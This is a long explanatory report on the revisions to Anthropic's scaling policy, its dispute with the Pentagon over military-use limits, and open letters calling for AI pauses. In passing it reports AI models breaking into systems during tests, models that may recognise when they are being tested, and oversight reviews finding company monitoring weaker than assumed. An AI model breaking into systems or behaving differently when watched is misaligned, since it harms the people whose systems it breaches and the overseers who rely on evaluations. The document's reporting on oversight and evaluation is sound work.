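Anthropic revised its Responsible Scaling Policy three times before withdrawing the promise to pause, and some of those revisions loosened the policy. In the first version, from September 2023, the company wrote "we commit to pause the scaling" of its models, or hold back their release, whenever its ability to build them exceeded its ability to follow the matching safety procedures. Zvi Mowshowitz quotes the sentence in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* because it became central to the later dispute.

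In *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis for GovAI, Williams and Freund found one narrow exception in that first version. Anthropic might loosen its restrictions in an "extreme emergency", such as a malicious developer building models so recklessly that a global catastrophe was imminent and AI could help prevent it. Version 2.0, from October 2024, had a much wider escape clause that covered ordinary competitors. Anthropic could lower its safeguards if another developer "will pass, or be on track to imminently pass" one of Anthropic's capability thresholds without equivalent protections. Anthropic would then have to make a serious case to the US government for regulation.

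The changelog in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) also lists smaller changes. Version 2.0 doubled the interval between full rounds of tests from three months to six. The latest round had been three days late, and Anthropic said the longer interval would avoid rushed work. In March 2025 the company dropped its commitment to define the tests for each safety level by the time it reached the one below. Evan Hubinger, an Anthropic researcher, had cited a commitment of this kind as evidence that the policy could halt the company. In May 2025, the month it first activated its ASL-3 safeguards, Anthropic decided that ASL-3 security measures did not have to stop sophisticated insiders from stealing a model.

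Anthropic gave a reason each time it revised its policy, but Mowshowitz complained that requirements changed "when inconvenient". Not every revision weakened the policy. Version 2.0, for example, introduced the rule that led Anthropic to apply ASL-3 protections in 2025 before it knew whether its model needed them.

### What version 3.0 dropped, kept and added

On 24 February 2026 Anthropic replaced the whole policy.

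| Subject | Versions 1 and 2 | Version 3.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Pausing when safeguards are missing | Promised, with an escape clause | Dropped, except in two situations that depend on competitors |
| ASL-3 protections against chemical and biological weapons | Required | Kept, whatever competitors do |
| Protecting model weights from state-backed thieves | Required at higher capability levels | Recommended to the whole industry |
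| A documented case that misalignment risks are acceptable | Required once a model could do an entry-level researcher's job | Recommended to the whole industry, at a higher threshold |
| Radiological and nuclear weapons | Covered | Dropped without explanation |
| Responsible Scaling Officer and anonymous reporting of breaches | Required | Kept |
| Risk Report on all public models and the riskiest internal ones | Not required | Required every three to six months |
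| Frontier Safety Roadmap, a public list of safety goals | Not required | Required, but the goals are not binding |

Anthropic still promises to delay its work in two situations, both involving "highly capable" models, which it defined as models that can compress two years of AI progress into one. If it has such a model and clear evidence that no competitor will soon match it, it will wait until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained. If it has strong evidence that every competitor at that level can make such an argument, it will wait until its own precautions are as good as theirs. Neither promise applies if Anthropic is in a close race with even one careless rival, the situation it gave as its reason for rewriting the policy.

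The rewrite also changed which safeguards Anthropic starts with. As Williams and Freund explain, Anthropic used to start with strong safeguards and could lower them if competitors did less. Now it starts with weaker ones and adds to them if competitors do more or if it has a clear lead. When Anthropic didn't know what rivals were doing, the old policy kept the strong safeguards in place, but the new one doesn't require it to add them.

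Both promises to delay also depend on a definition that Anthropic rewrote twice in the next five months. Under version 3.4, from July 2026, a model counts as highly capable if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost. It also counts if AI progress doubles in speed, plausibly because of automated research. If computing power and algorithmic efficiency each triple in a normal year, their combined effect grows 3 × 3 = 9 times. At double speed, it would grow 9 × 9 = 81 times in a year. Steady progress does not meet the threshold, even if progress would be far slower without AI. Anthropic acknowledged that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize".

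In April 2026 the company clarified that it could still pause in other circumstances. In the July text, "we would strongly consider pausing" replaced the 2023 wording, "we commit to pause".

### The company's case

Holden Karnofsky, who had helped METR develop the idea of responsible scaling policies in 2023, led the work on version 3.0. He joined Anthropic full-time in January 2025 and began pushing for a rewrite the next month.

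Anthropic mainly argued that if one developer stopped while the others carried on, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the one that stopped would lose its ability to do safety research. The company admitted that this situation had not yet arisen. Karnofsky added that some companies just behind the frontier would treat a lone pause as an opportunity, and that in the political climate of early 2026 a company that stopped to raise the alarm would look deluded.

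Williams and Freund agree that no developer can solve this problem alone, but they think a pause could have credibly signaled danger and moved others to act. Nobody had tested either prediction. When OpenAI paused some of its work that August, several safety experts approved, but by then a real break-in had made the danger obvious.

Karnofsky's second argument is that the old policy made it harder to judge models honestly. Anthropic's leaders thought their models might well cross the next thresholds within two years, and the policy seemed to require defences against state-backed thieves once they did. Karnofsky saw no way to build those defences in time without a pause, possibly of several years, or something with much the same effect. A report that Anthropic cited, from the research organisation RAND, calls the most demanding level of protection "currently not possible". Employees therefore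 had a strong reason to conclude that a model hadn't crossed the threshold, because declaring that it had would in effect have meant proposing to stop the company.

On 10 February 2026 Anthropic determined that Claude Opus 4.6 could not yet do an entry-level researcher's job, but conceded that it was getting harder to be sure. Two weeks later it abolished that threshold. The judgement may well have been correct, and the company published a report on the model's sabotage risk anyway, but outsiders could not easily tell whether the judgement was sincere or just convenient. The argument is also awkward for Anthropic because it implies that the old policy may have biased the company's earlier findings.

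It was also harder than Anthropic had expected to tell whether a model had crossed a threshold. Its models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue that the risk was low, but passing them did not show that the risk was high. A large laboratory trial did not settle the question, partly because stronger models were available by the time such studies finished. Anthropic could respond to this uncertainty by adding its own safeguards, but it had little evidence to persuade governments or rivals to do the same.

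Karnofsky also says a voluntary pause was never a core goal. He had hoped that policies like Anthropic's would give regulators working practices to impose on everyone, which would have removed the disadvantage of going first. That was a reasonable hope in 2023, when prominent scientists were speaking out and governments convened a summit. Anthropic wrote that by February 2026 safety had yet to gain meaningful traction in federal politics. Some laws did require developers to publish safety frameworks, but Karnofsky thought none came close to making companies pause.

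### The critics' case

Hardly any critics wanted Anthropic to pause just to keep its word. Oliver Habryka, who runs an online forum where many AI safety researchers write, called the old policy "obviously unworkable" and thought the company was right to abandon it. He and Mowshowitz object that Anthropic had let people believe the promise was firm and had benefited from that belief.

The critics have some evidence. When one wrote that the scaling policy did not make clear when Anthropic would pause, Hubinger replied that the conditions were "very clear" and that the critic obviously hadn't read it. Habryka says employees told him more than a dozen times that the policy bound the company to the mast, as Odysseus was bound so that he could not steer towards the Sirens. According to Ruben Bloom, another critic, Anthropic staff reassured people in 2022 that the company would not push the frontier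 of AI capabilities, and when it did so anyway, the scaling policy became the new reason not to worry.

Karnofsky answered that he had seen few specifics about who promised what, or about who had made important plans because of those promises. Hubinger's posts are public, but most of the other assurances came in private conversations, so it is hard to establish how much people relied on them. Hubinger maintains that he was describing where the lines were and never said they would not move.

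But if the company can move the lines, it's unclear what they commit it to. Mowshowitz concluded that Anthropic now makes "no commitments, only statements of intent". Karnofsky objected that changing the policy had taken him a year of hard work, so Anthropic could hardly rewrite it on a whim. That difficulty is a real constraint, and might have forced a pause if a model had unexpectedly crossed a threshold in 2025. But Anthropic released several generations of models during that year. The board had to approve the change after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that chooses some of Anthropic's directors, but the people who had relied on the promise had no vote.

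### A mixed verdict from GovAI

Williams and Freund disliked the rewrite at first but came to see it more favourably. They saw three options for Anthropic: keep the promise and pause, keep it and use the escape clause when the time came, or drop it openly and offer something else. They preferred the last, because a company that planned to use its escape clause would be tempted to argue that it was adding little to the risk even when it was adding a lot. They had also doubted that Anthropic would ever pause. Still, they think the change makes the company more likely to release a model with unacceptable risks, because doing so will now attract less criticism.

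They also pointed out that Anthropic could have promised more without committing to a pause, for example by guaranteeing a minimum number of staff for its safety goals or requiring the board's approval before releasing very capable models. The company currently sets its own goals and judges its own progress. By 2 April, five weeks after publishing its first roadmap, Anthropic reported that it had achieved two of its goals, which were to launch a set of ambitious security research projects and to finish an internal report on how it retains data. Launching projects is easier than completing them, but Anthropic then replaced the first goal with more detailed ones.

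### Whether other companies followed

Williams and Freund worried that other developers would use the rewrite as an excuse to weaken their own promises. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (July 2026) seems to support that fear. Seven outside reviewers graded nine companies on 37 indicators, using evidence up to 3 June. They found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped pledges to pause unilaterally near danger thresholds, and that some had made their pledges depend on what competitors do.

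All four companies were under similar competitive pressure, which could have led them to similar changes without any of them following another. The dates do not show that they all copied Anthropic's rewrite. OpenAI added its escape clause in 2025, before version 3.0 existed, and Anthropic's own clause about competitors was older still. OpenAI's clause is stricter than Anthropic's 2024 one. It applies only once a rival has released a dangerous system without comparable safeguards, and it requires OpenAI to stay more protective than that rival. Anthropic's clause required only that a rival be on track to pass a threshold, and Anthropic never used it before replacing the policy.

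The institute is not a neutral judge. It organised the March 2023 pause letter, and its chair, Max Tegmark, said in July that AI companies were "sprinting toward a cliff". Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* says several of the reviewers share significant concerns about advanced AI. They include David Krueger, who had suggested the one-sentence form of the extinction statement. Mistral, which came last, objected that the index penalises developers of open-weight models. The institute's and reviewers' leanings matter more for the grades than for the finding about pauses, at least in Anthropic's case, because Williams and Freund, who are more sympathetic to the company, also report that it dropped its promise.

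The rewrite did little damage to Anthropic's standing in the index. The reviewers urged the company to reverse it, but Anthropic kept its C+ from the previous winter, the highest overall grade. In the institute's breakdown, it also had the best grade for safety frameworks, a B-. A company that wanted only to stay ahead of its rivals in such rankings could therefore have dropped the promise without losing its lead.

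### Disclosure in place of a promise

Karnofsky expects Risk Reports to be more honest than the old assessments, because Anthropic can now admit that a model is dangerous without having to stop. The company had already tried the format under the old policy. *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) was practice for duties that might arise later, and METR reviewed it. So a developer can publish such reports while also promising to pause. People still disagree about whether a developer will report candidly when a bad result would force it to stop.

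In its August *Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic rated the risk from misaligned models "low" and acknowledged several limitations, including that its models might recognise tests more often than it believed. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes assessed the internal version for METR in October, in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). Their best guess was that the risk was low, but mainly because the models' abilities were limited. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and doubted that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. Based on examples missing from the public version, they also thought the company's monitoring was weaker than outsiders would suppose.

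The review added information that readers would not have learned from the company's own public report. But Anthropic did not have to do anything in response. Under its policy, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer decide whether to go ahead. The board and the trust must approve a report only if the company relies heavily on the argument that rivals' models create much of the risk anyway. In 2025, by contrast, doubt about a single threshold was enough to require stricter safeguards.

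Preparing for an outside review can uncover problems. In July, Anthropic searched about 141,000 test transcripts for break-ins by its own models, but the search missed some transcripts. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, 2026) explains that staff came across these while gathering material for METR and found a fourth case in them. The company then searched roughly 481 million transcripts and found no other cases as serious.

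The terms of METR's access also changed that autumn. For the October review, Jurkovic and colleagues had only the Risk Report to work from. Anthropic could have vetoed publication or redacted any part, but did neither. On 15 October the company announced that six METR staff were getting nearly the same access as its own risk team. Anthropic would have no veto over publication of their risk analysis, according to *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず* (春夏冬, 2026).

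Two METR assessments followed on 5 November. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had in mid-July was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the evaluators found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers move faster. METR could still publish its main conclusions and disclose the redactions. Greater access let METR see more, but much of it was too commercially sensitive to publish, so the public had to rely on METR's judgement.

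In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) argued in September that nobody should rely on METR. Gyges considers METR too small and too close to Anthropic, and notes that Anthropic can revoke METR's authority at any time. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to people at AI companies and that it shares a building with some of them. Anthropic's policy excludes reviewers who have relatives, partners or housemates at the company, but not those who have friends there. The October and November reviews are evidence against the harshest version of this criticism, since METR publicly disagreed with Anthropic on important points. The objection about authority still stands, because METR can report a danger but cannot make Anthropic stop.

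Anthropic stopped some training in the summer of 2026, after the break-ins, so a company that has given up its promise to pause may still do so. But outsiders could not have predicted that pause from the Risk Reports or used a report to demand it. If a report ever concludes that the risk is unacceptable, any response will depend on whether employees, customers and governments are willing to act on it.

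### What the old policy had already changed

Before the rewrite, the policy had led Anthropic to build safeguards it might otherwise have neglected. Karnofsky believes the company would not have made its models so hard to trick into helping with chemical and biological weapons without a policy very much like it. Largely because of the policy, researchers prioritized the classifiers that block such requests. Getting the classifiers to work then required help from many departments that had other priorities. Engineers had to build them into the company's products, other staff had to handle complaints from customers whose harmless requests had been blocked, and partners that sold the models on other platforms had to run the classifiers too. The Responsible Scaling Officer met regularly with the teams involved.

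Karnofsky helped invent these policies, so he has a reason to think well of them, but he was also arguing for scrapping the central promise of this one. He isn't sure the work on classifiers deserved all the effort it received, and he considers the results for security mixed. The policy helped Anthropic build up its security staff, but it also focused their work on a few measures, such as limiting how fast data could leave its systems, that may not have been the best use of their time.

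The written record also had a smaller effect. When Anthropic activated ASL-3, it published a report explaining how its safeguards worked. Afterwards, when someone proposed weakening a safeguard, colleagues often pointed out that the company would have to explain the change in its next update.

Anthropic also takes credit for the frameworks that OpenAI and Google DeepMind published three and eight months after its own, and for some of the ideas in later laws. It probably deserves part of that credit, since it published first and the other frameworks were broadly similar. But the British government was also encouraging such policies at the time.

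None of these effects required Anthropic to pause. The prospect of delaying a model was enough to make Anthropic build the ASL-3 safeguards in time, with what it called a reasonable burden. But Karnofsky saw no practical way to meet the next set of requirements, and Anthropic rewrote the policy before any model required it to meet them or stop.

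## Limits on military use and the cost of keeping them

On 24 February 2026, the day Anthropic withdrew its promise to pause, Dario Amodei met Pete Hegseth, the Secretary of War. Hegseth wanted Anthropic to also drop two restrictions that barred the military from using its model, Claude, for mass surveillance of Americans or for lethal autonomous warfare, in which weapons attack without a human decision. Anthropic kept both restrictions, and nine months later it was still in court over the penalties that followed. Google had gone further in 2018 by renouncing weapons work altogether, but it dropped that promise in 2025 without a comparable fight.

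### Google and Project Maven

The Pentagon set up Project Maven in 2017 to apply machine learning to military data, starting with drone footage. Software would pick out objects such as vehicles so that analysts did not have to watch every hour of video. Google supplied some of the technology, and many of its employees learned of this only in early 2018. More than 3,000 of them signed a letter telling the chief executive, Sundar Pichai, that Google "should not be in the business of war", and about a dozen resigned.

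In June 2018 the head of Google's cloud business told staff that the company would not renew the Maven contract when it ran out the following year. Days later Pichai published AI principles under which Google would not build AI for weapons, or for surveillance that violated international norms, but would keep working with the military in areas such as cybersecurity and search and rescue. The protest almost certainly caused this change. In internal emails that reporters obtained, managers hoped the work would grow from about $15 million to as much as $250 million a year, so Google would probably have renewed the contract if its staff had not objected.

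Even the larger sum was less than 0.2% of the revenue of Google's parent company that year. Google may have given up more in October, when it withdrew from bidding for a Pentagon cloud contract worth up to $10 billion. It said it could not be sure the work would fit its principles, but it also lacked some of the security certifications the contract required.

The military continued Maven without Google, using other contractors, including Palantir. Rivals did not copy the principle, and that autumn Microsoft and Amazon said publicly that they would keep supplying the armed forces. Google's military business recovered while the principle was in force, and in 2022 the company won a share of another Pentagon cloud contract, worth up to $9 billion.

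In February 2025 Google removed its list of AI uses it would not pursue, which had lasted six years and eight months. Demis Hassabis and James Manyika, a senior Google executive, wrote that democracies should lead in AI and that companies and governments with shared values should work together to support national security. Because the list was only company policy, Google could delete it without asking a customer, a regulator or the employees who had fought for it.

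### The autonomous weapons pledge of 2018

A month after Google published its principles, the Future of Life Institute released a pledge on lethal autonomous weapons. Signers promised to "neither participate in nor support the development, manufacture, trade, or use" of weapons that select and attack targets without human intervention. DeepMind signed as an organisation, and its founders, Hassabis, Shane Legg and Mustafa Suleyman, signed as individuals. In all, more than 160 organisations and about 2,400 people signed, including Elon Musk.

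The pledge was specific, but it required little of most signers because they did not make weapons. When DeepMind's founders sold the company to Google in 2014, they reportedly insisted that nobody use its technology for military purposes, so signing the pledge committed them to less than they had already demanded.

Hassabis later signed the post explaining why Google dropped its weapons principle. Suleyman became head of consumer AI at Microsoft, a large military supplier, and Musk founded xAI, which sells to the Pentagon. None of this clearly breaks the pledge. A company can drop a general ban on weapons work without building a weapon that chooses its own targets. Nobody in 2018 had to decide whether selling a general-purpose model to an army counts as "support".

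But these companies' current sales terms make the pledge harder to keep. US military policy requires "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force and does not prohibit autonomous weapons. *The Pentagon Has Officially Blacklisted Anthropic. Here's Why* (Urwin, 2026) reports that Google, OpenAI and xAI agreed to lift all guardrails for government users in unclassified settings. A developer that accepts every lawful use has no contractual way to keep its model out of autonomous weapons.

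### What Anthropic refused

Anthropic was a willing military supplier. According to Metz's *A Guide to the Pentagon’s Dance With Anthropic and OpenAI*, it was the only company providing AI for the Pentagon's classified systems, largely through a partnership with Palantir. Its terms for military users already allowed offensive cyber operations and the analysis of foreign intelligence. The Pentagon had given the company a Top Secret clearance and an agreement worth up to $200 million over two years with the two limits in place.

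In autumn 2025 the Pentagon asked Anthropic to accept "all lawful uses" instead. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), Anthropic agreed to drop most of its remaining restrictions, but not these two. Amodei argued that Claude was not yet reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare, and that AI enabled kinds of surveillance that existing law was not written to address.

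At the February meeting Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to agree to supply Claude without limits. If it refused, he would label it a supply-chain risk, a designation the government normally applies to companies with ties to China, and cut it off from every federal agency, or he might instead use the Defense Production Act to compel it. Amodei refused publicly on 26 February. The next day President Trump ordered all federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology, and Hegseth banned military contractors from doing any business with the company. Anthropic received the formal designation on 4 March.

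The limits were less rigid than they appeared in the public argument. On the morning of 4 March, Emil Michael, the under secretary leading the talks, wrote in an email to Amodei about the latest draft contract, "I think we are very close here". Michael also said that in December Anthropic had raised the possibility of exceptions if the Pentagon called to ask for permission in real time.

Anthropic estimated that the full penalties would cut its revenue from defence contractors and similar clients by 50 to 100%, and its total 2026 revenue by several billion dollars. It made these estimates for a lawsuit in which it had to show harm, and a court blocked many of the penalties within a month. One partner did switch to a competitor's model for work with the Food and Drug Administration, and more than a hundred business customers contacted Anthropic with worries about the designation. Consumers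 were more supportive. Urwin notes that Claude overtook ChatGPT as the most downloaded app in the United States shortly after the news broke.

### Two laws and two rulings

Hegseth had designated Anthropic under two laws, so the company sued in two courts on 9 March. In California, Judge Rita Lin blocked the government's measures on 26 March. If the Pentagon had real security concerns, she wrote, it "could just stop using Claude" (The Week's *Judge sides with Anthropic in Pentagon AI fight*). The government appealed but did not ask for an emergency stay, and both sides agreed to put that appeal on hold.

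Lin ruled for Anthropic on nearly all its claims on 27 August. She found that the government had violated the First Amendment by punishing the company for criticising it in public, and had denied the company a proper hearing. The law in her case concerns an "adversary" who might sabotage or subvert a military system, and she found no evidence that Anthropic could see, alter or shut down Claude once the Pentagon had installed it.

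The federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., ruled the other way on 25 September, by two to one. It applied a 2018 law that covers the risk of "any person" manipulating a product to deny its function. The majority held that the law "turns on what Anthropic does, not why", according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026). Anthropic shapes each new version of Claude in training, and the military cannot use an old version forever. In dissent, Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson wrote that the law does not reach "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions" (ABC News' *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk* (2026)).

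The judges also disagreed about why Anthropic was punished. Lin thought it was for the company's public criticism, while the majority in Washington thought it was for refusing to accept a contract term. If Lin is right, a company that refused quietly might lose only the contract. If the majority is right, any supplier that insists on such a limit risks the same label, and Henderson warned that Anthropic's replacement would face that choice.

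Both rulings stood at the end of September, so the label under the 2018 law remained in force while Lin's order blocked the wider bans. Observers expected the government to appeal against her August decision too. On 13 October Anthropic asked the full Washington court to rehear its case. The court had not yet decided on 20 November, when Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that it would probably agree. Morse based this on three major cases since 2018 in which the full court had reversed rulings that favoured the executive.

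### Who should decide what is lawful

The Pentagon's main argument is about democracy. Voters choose a president, who appoints the people in charge of the armed forces, and Congress writes the laws that bind them. If a supplier such as Anthropic can forbid uses that the law allows, its unelected executives are making military policy without answering to the public. The appeals court majority in Washington accepted much of this argument, writing that "it is the President and the Secretary of War" who must balance the risks (Stanciuc (2026), in *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic*).

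The America First Policy Institute's *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* also makes a practical argument, contending that a supplier able to withhold or alter critical technology creates an operational risk even if it means no harm. A commander cannot stop mid-operation to ask a company in San Francisco for an exception. The judges also worried about models that might shut down unexpectedly. Huamani (2026) reports in *Judge* that, according to government lawyers, AI models are too large and opaque for the Pentagon to inspect the way it inspects hardware, which leaves it dependent on the supplier's good faith.

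Anthropic agreed that the Pentagon, not private companies, makes military decisions, and said it had never objected to a particular operation. It had offered to help the military move to another supplier, and Hegseth told Amodei that he had many other vendors who had never raised such concerns. One company's refusal to sell for certain purposes therefore did not stop the government from pursuing them. The democratic argument would be much stronger if every capable developer refused, because the companies would then have set a limit that no legislature had voted for. Even so, the argument is a better reason to change suppliers than to forbid contractors from doing unrelated business with the company that refused.

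What counts as "lawful" can also change. The executive branch interprets many of the relevant rules itself and can revise military policy on autonomous weapons without a new law. Several experts whom Metz interviewed wanted Congress to settle the question, which neither a contract nor a designation can do.

### What rivals accepted

Sam Altman opened talks with the Pentagon the day after Hegseth's meeting with Amodei. He urged officials not to label Anthropic a risk and said OpenAI shared its objections to mass surveillance and autonomous weapons. Hours after Anthropic's deadline passed, he announced a deal that let the Pentagon use OpenAI's models on classified systems for any lawful purpose.

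OpenAI said it would protect its principles by other means. It would run the models on its own cloud service, keep control of their safeguards and involve staff with security clearances. Katrina Mulligan, who leads its national security partnerships, argued that this matters more than the wording of a contract, because the military can't build a model directly into a weapon if it can reach the model only through the cloud. Her argument is a serious one, since Anthropic's limits were purely contractual and it could not see what the military asked Claude to do. But a model in the cloud can still analyse surveillance data or help choose targets.

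Three days later, after a backlash, OpenAI amended the contract to say that nobody shall "intentionally" use its systems for domestic surveillance of Americans. Anthropic's refusal probably contributed to this change, because it had led people to judge the deal by how it handled surveillance. Altman also admitted that the original had been rushed. The new wording is weaker than a ban, since the Pentagon could still analyse data about Americans that it had collected inadvertently while watching foreigners. Alan Rozenshtein, a law professor, told Metz that if the government broke the terms, OpenAI could at most cancel the service and sue for damages.

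Employees of OpenAI and Google went further than their employers. In March a group of them, acting in a personal capacity, filed a brief supporting Anthropic in the Washington court, and they filed again in April. Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* lists briefs for Anthropic from retired military leaders, 149 former judges, Catholic theologians and technology trade associations, but none from a rival developer in its own name. In the California case, 38 people from major AI companies warned that the penalties would discourage experts from debating how governments might misuse the technology.

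### The two commitments compared

| | Google's weapons principle | Anthropic's two limits |
|---|---|---|
| Cost | Maven, and perhaps a chance at a $10 billion contract | A $200 million agreement, other federal work and possibly billions in revenue |
| Duration | June 2018 to February 2025 | At least two years before the dispute, and still in place when Anthropic sued |
| Military practice | Maven continued with other contractors | The Pentagon kept its demand for all lawful uses and turned to OpenAI |
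| Other firms | Microsoft and Amazon reaffirmed their military work | OpenAI added a clause on surveillance, but also took the business |

Anthropic gave up far more than Google, and its refusal is one of the clearest costly signals any frontier developer has sent. But neither company demonstrably stopped the military from doing anything. The Pentagon kept using Claude during the transition, including in the bombing campaign against Iran. The amended OpenAI contract is the most likely to have changed military practice, but outsiders cannot tell whether it has prevented any surveillance.

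### Why these limits outlasted the promise to pause

It was much easier to check whether Anthropic had kept the limits than whether it had kept the pause promise, which had depended on the company's judgement of its own models. Without testing a model, outsiders could see whether Anthropic had accepted "all lawful uses" by the 27 February deadline, although they could not check how the Pentagon used Claude afterwards.

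It also mattered that the limits were terms in agreements with a customer. Anthropic could remove them only by agreeing to new terms, in this case under a public ultimatum, whereas it could revise its scaling policy, and Google its weapons principle, without a customer's consent.

Keeping the military limits also seemed less damaging at first than keeping the pause promise. Holden Karnofsky thought that keeping the pause promise might stop Anthropic's development for years. The military limits initially put one group of customers at risk, and Anthropic could go on training models and selling them to everyone else. But by 26 February it knew that Hegseth was threatening much more than a cancelled contract, and it refused anyway, so the smaller initial risk cannot be the whole explanation for why it kept the limits.

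Competition weakened the two promises differently. Anthropic had argued that if one developer paused alone, the most careless developers would set the pace. A rival could also replace Claude in the military, perhaps with a less reliable model. But refusing would still achieve part of Anthropic's aim, keeping its own model from killing someone by mistake, even if no other developer acted.

Staff support probably helped Anthropic keep the limits, though the evidence is mostly indirect. Anthropic told the court that giving them up would "erode the very purpose for which our company was founded", and a company that recruits on that purpose would find it hard to explain such a decision to its employees. Workers at competing firms publicly supported the limits. The pause promise had much weaker support by 2026, even among critics of the rewrite.

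Keeping the limits may cost Anthropic more business. After the September ruling, lawyers at the firm Blank Rome advised military contractors to assess whether to stop using Anthropic's products entirely, according to Law360's *What Anthropic Security Ruling Means For Gov't Contractors*. If the label survives the appeals, Anthropic will lose these contractors' business to its rivals for as long as it keeps the limits.

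## Pause letters and employee petitions

Google employees ended the company's work on Maven by protesting to their own managers. Slowing the whole industry is harder because it requires persuading several rival companies at once. Since 2023, people who want such a slowdown have mostly tried open letters. The Future of Life Institute organised the pause letter of March 2023 and the superintelligence statement of October 2025, and employees of AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* in July 2026.

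| | Pause letter | Superintelligence statement | *Pacing the Frontier* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Request | Stop training models more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months | Prohibit superintelligence until scientists agree it is safe and the public wants it | Help build tools for slowing automated AI research |
| Addressed to | All AI labs, then governments | Nobody by name | The US government |
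| Signers | More than 30,000 | More than 50,000 | 1,324 by 2 August 2026 |
| Support inside frontier developers | A few researchers | No chief executive | One chief executive, several chief scientists and two companies |
| What a developer would have to do | Hold back its largest training runs | Give up a goal it had announced | Nothing |

The superintelligence statement, like the pause letter, is a divisive demand. *Pacing the Frontier* is the only one of the three that many people at the leading companies would sign.

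### Six months in 2023

*Pause Giant AI Experiments* is dated 22 March 2023, eight days after OpenAI released GPT-4. It called on every lab to "immediately pause for at least 6 months" the training of systems more powerful than GPT-4. The pause was to be public and verifiable, and governments were to impose one if the labs did not arrange it quickly. During the pause, developers could keep working on existing systems and would write shared safety protocols for independent experts to audit.

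Yoshua Bengio, Elon Musk and the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak signed the pause letter, but the chief executives of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic did not. In *Slowing down development of AI systems passing the Turing test*, Bengio wrote that he signed to alert the public, and that he probably would not have signed a year earlier, before AI sped up so unexpectedly. The letter did well at alerting the public, since it was news around the world within days.

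The pause letter failed as a demand on developers. Google announced in May that it was training Gemini to compete with GPT-4. Sam Altman's statement in April that OpenAI was not training GPT-5, and would not be for some time, looked a little like compliance. But the letter may not have been the reason, since Altman also complained that it lacked technical detail about where a pause was needed, and companies often wait after finishing one very large model before starting the next.

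Musk's conduct drew the most suspicion. He had incorporated a company called X.AI in Nevada on 9 March, thirteen days before the date on the letter. In April reporters learned of the company and of a purchase of thousands of AI chips. He announced xAI in July and released its chatbot, Grok, in November. These events made it easy to conclude that he wanted his rivals to pause while he caught up.

That may be right, but he did not have to break the letter's terms to do it. The pause covered only models more powerful than GPT-4, and the first Grok was weaker than GPT-4 in xAI's own tests. A limit set at the level of the leader's best model restrains the leader while letting everyone behind it catch up. OpenAI therefore had more to lose from the pause than a company with no model, whatever either thought about the danger.

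### A prohibition with no end date

The superintelligence statement called for "a prohibition on the development of superintelligence", meaning AI that far outperforms people at nearly every mental task. The ban would last until there was "broad scientific consensus" that developers could build it safely and controllably, and "strong public buy-in". According to the Center for AI Safety, more than 50,000 people signed, including five Nobel laureates, the two most cited scientists of all time, religious leaders, and political figures from the left and right. The center called them the broadest group ever to sign an open letter on AI safety.

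The signatories were a broad group of citizens, but the companies trying to build superintelligence did not sign, so the statement had almost none of the breadth that matters for developers' conduct. Meta had put "superintelligence" in the name of its AI division that summer. Two weeks after the statement came out, Microsoft announced a superintelligence team under Mustafa Suleyman, who said that whatever the team built would stay under human control.

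The statement called for far more than the pause letter, but in one way it was easier for developers to accept. Nobody had superintelligence in October 2025, so no company would have had to cancel a training run immediately. A developer could also argue that its next model was not superintelligence, and the statement gave no test for deciding.

### What *Pacing the Frontier* left out

Mowshowitz thought three features of the 2026 letter were essential to getting the signatures. It asked the government to prepare for a slowdown without asking anyone to begin one. It used the word "pace" where earlier campaigns had used "pause", "slowdown" or "shutdown". It also did not mention extinction, so people could sign without holding any particular view of how bad things could get.

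People with quite different views could sign the resulting text. Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures, did not know whether or when anyone would need to slow AI down, but thought it negligent to have no plan for doing so. Micah Carroll, who works on misalignment at OpenAI, thought the world might soon urgently want a coordinated slowdown or even an indefinite ban. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network told Nolan that many of the signers he had talked to "don't want a pause".

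According to Axios, Altman told reporters that OpenAI had also helped shape the petition's language. Its later endorsement is poor evidence that the petition changed OpenAI's position, since a company seldom helps write a request it intends to refuse. The endorsement was also cautious. OpenAI said the world would need to pace AI "at some point in the future", whereas Anthropic cited its own research from June as proof that the tools were already needed.

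Nate Soares, who expects superintelligence to kill everyone if companies build it with present methods, went through the letter clause by clause. He called it decent by the standards of 2024 but still too soft. His complaints and Mowshowitz's replies show what the drafters gave up.

The letter opens with the claim that a dramatically better future is possible but "not guaranteed". Soares read this as meaning that experts disagree over whether the chance of destroying civilisation is 2–20% or above 90%. He wrote that engineers who disagreed like that about a bridge would close it, and would not begin their joint statement with how much it could improve the commute. Mowshowitz conceded that the opening sentence was the letter's weakest.

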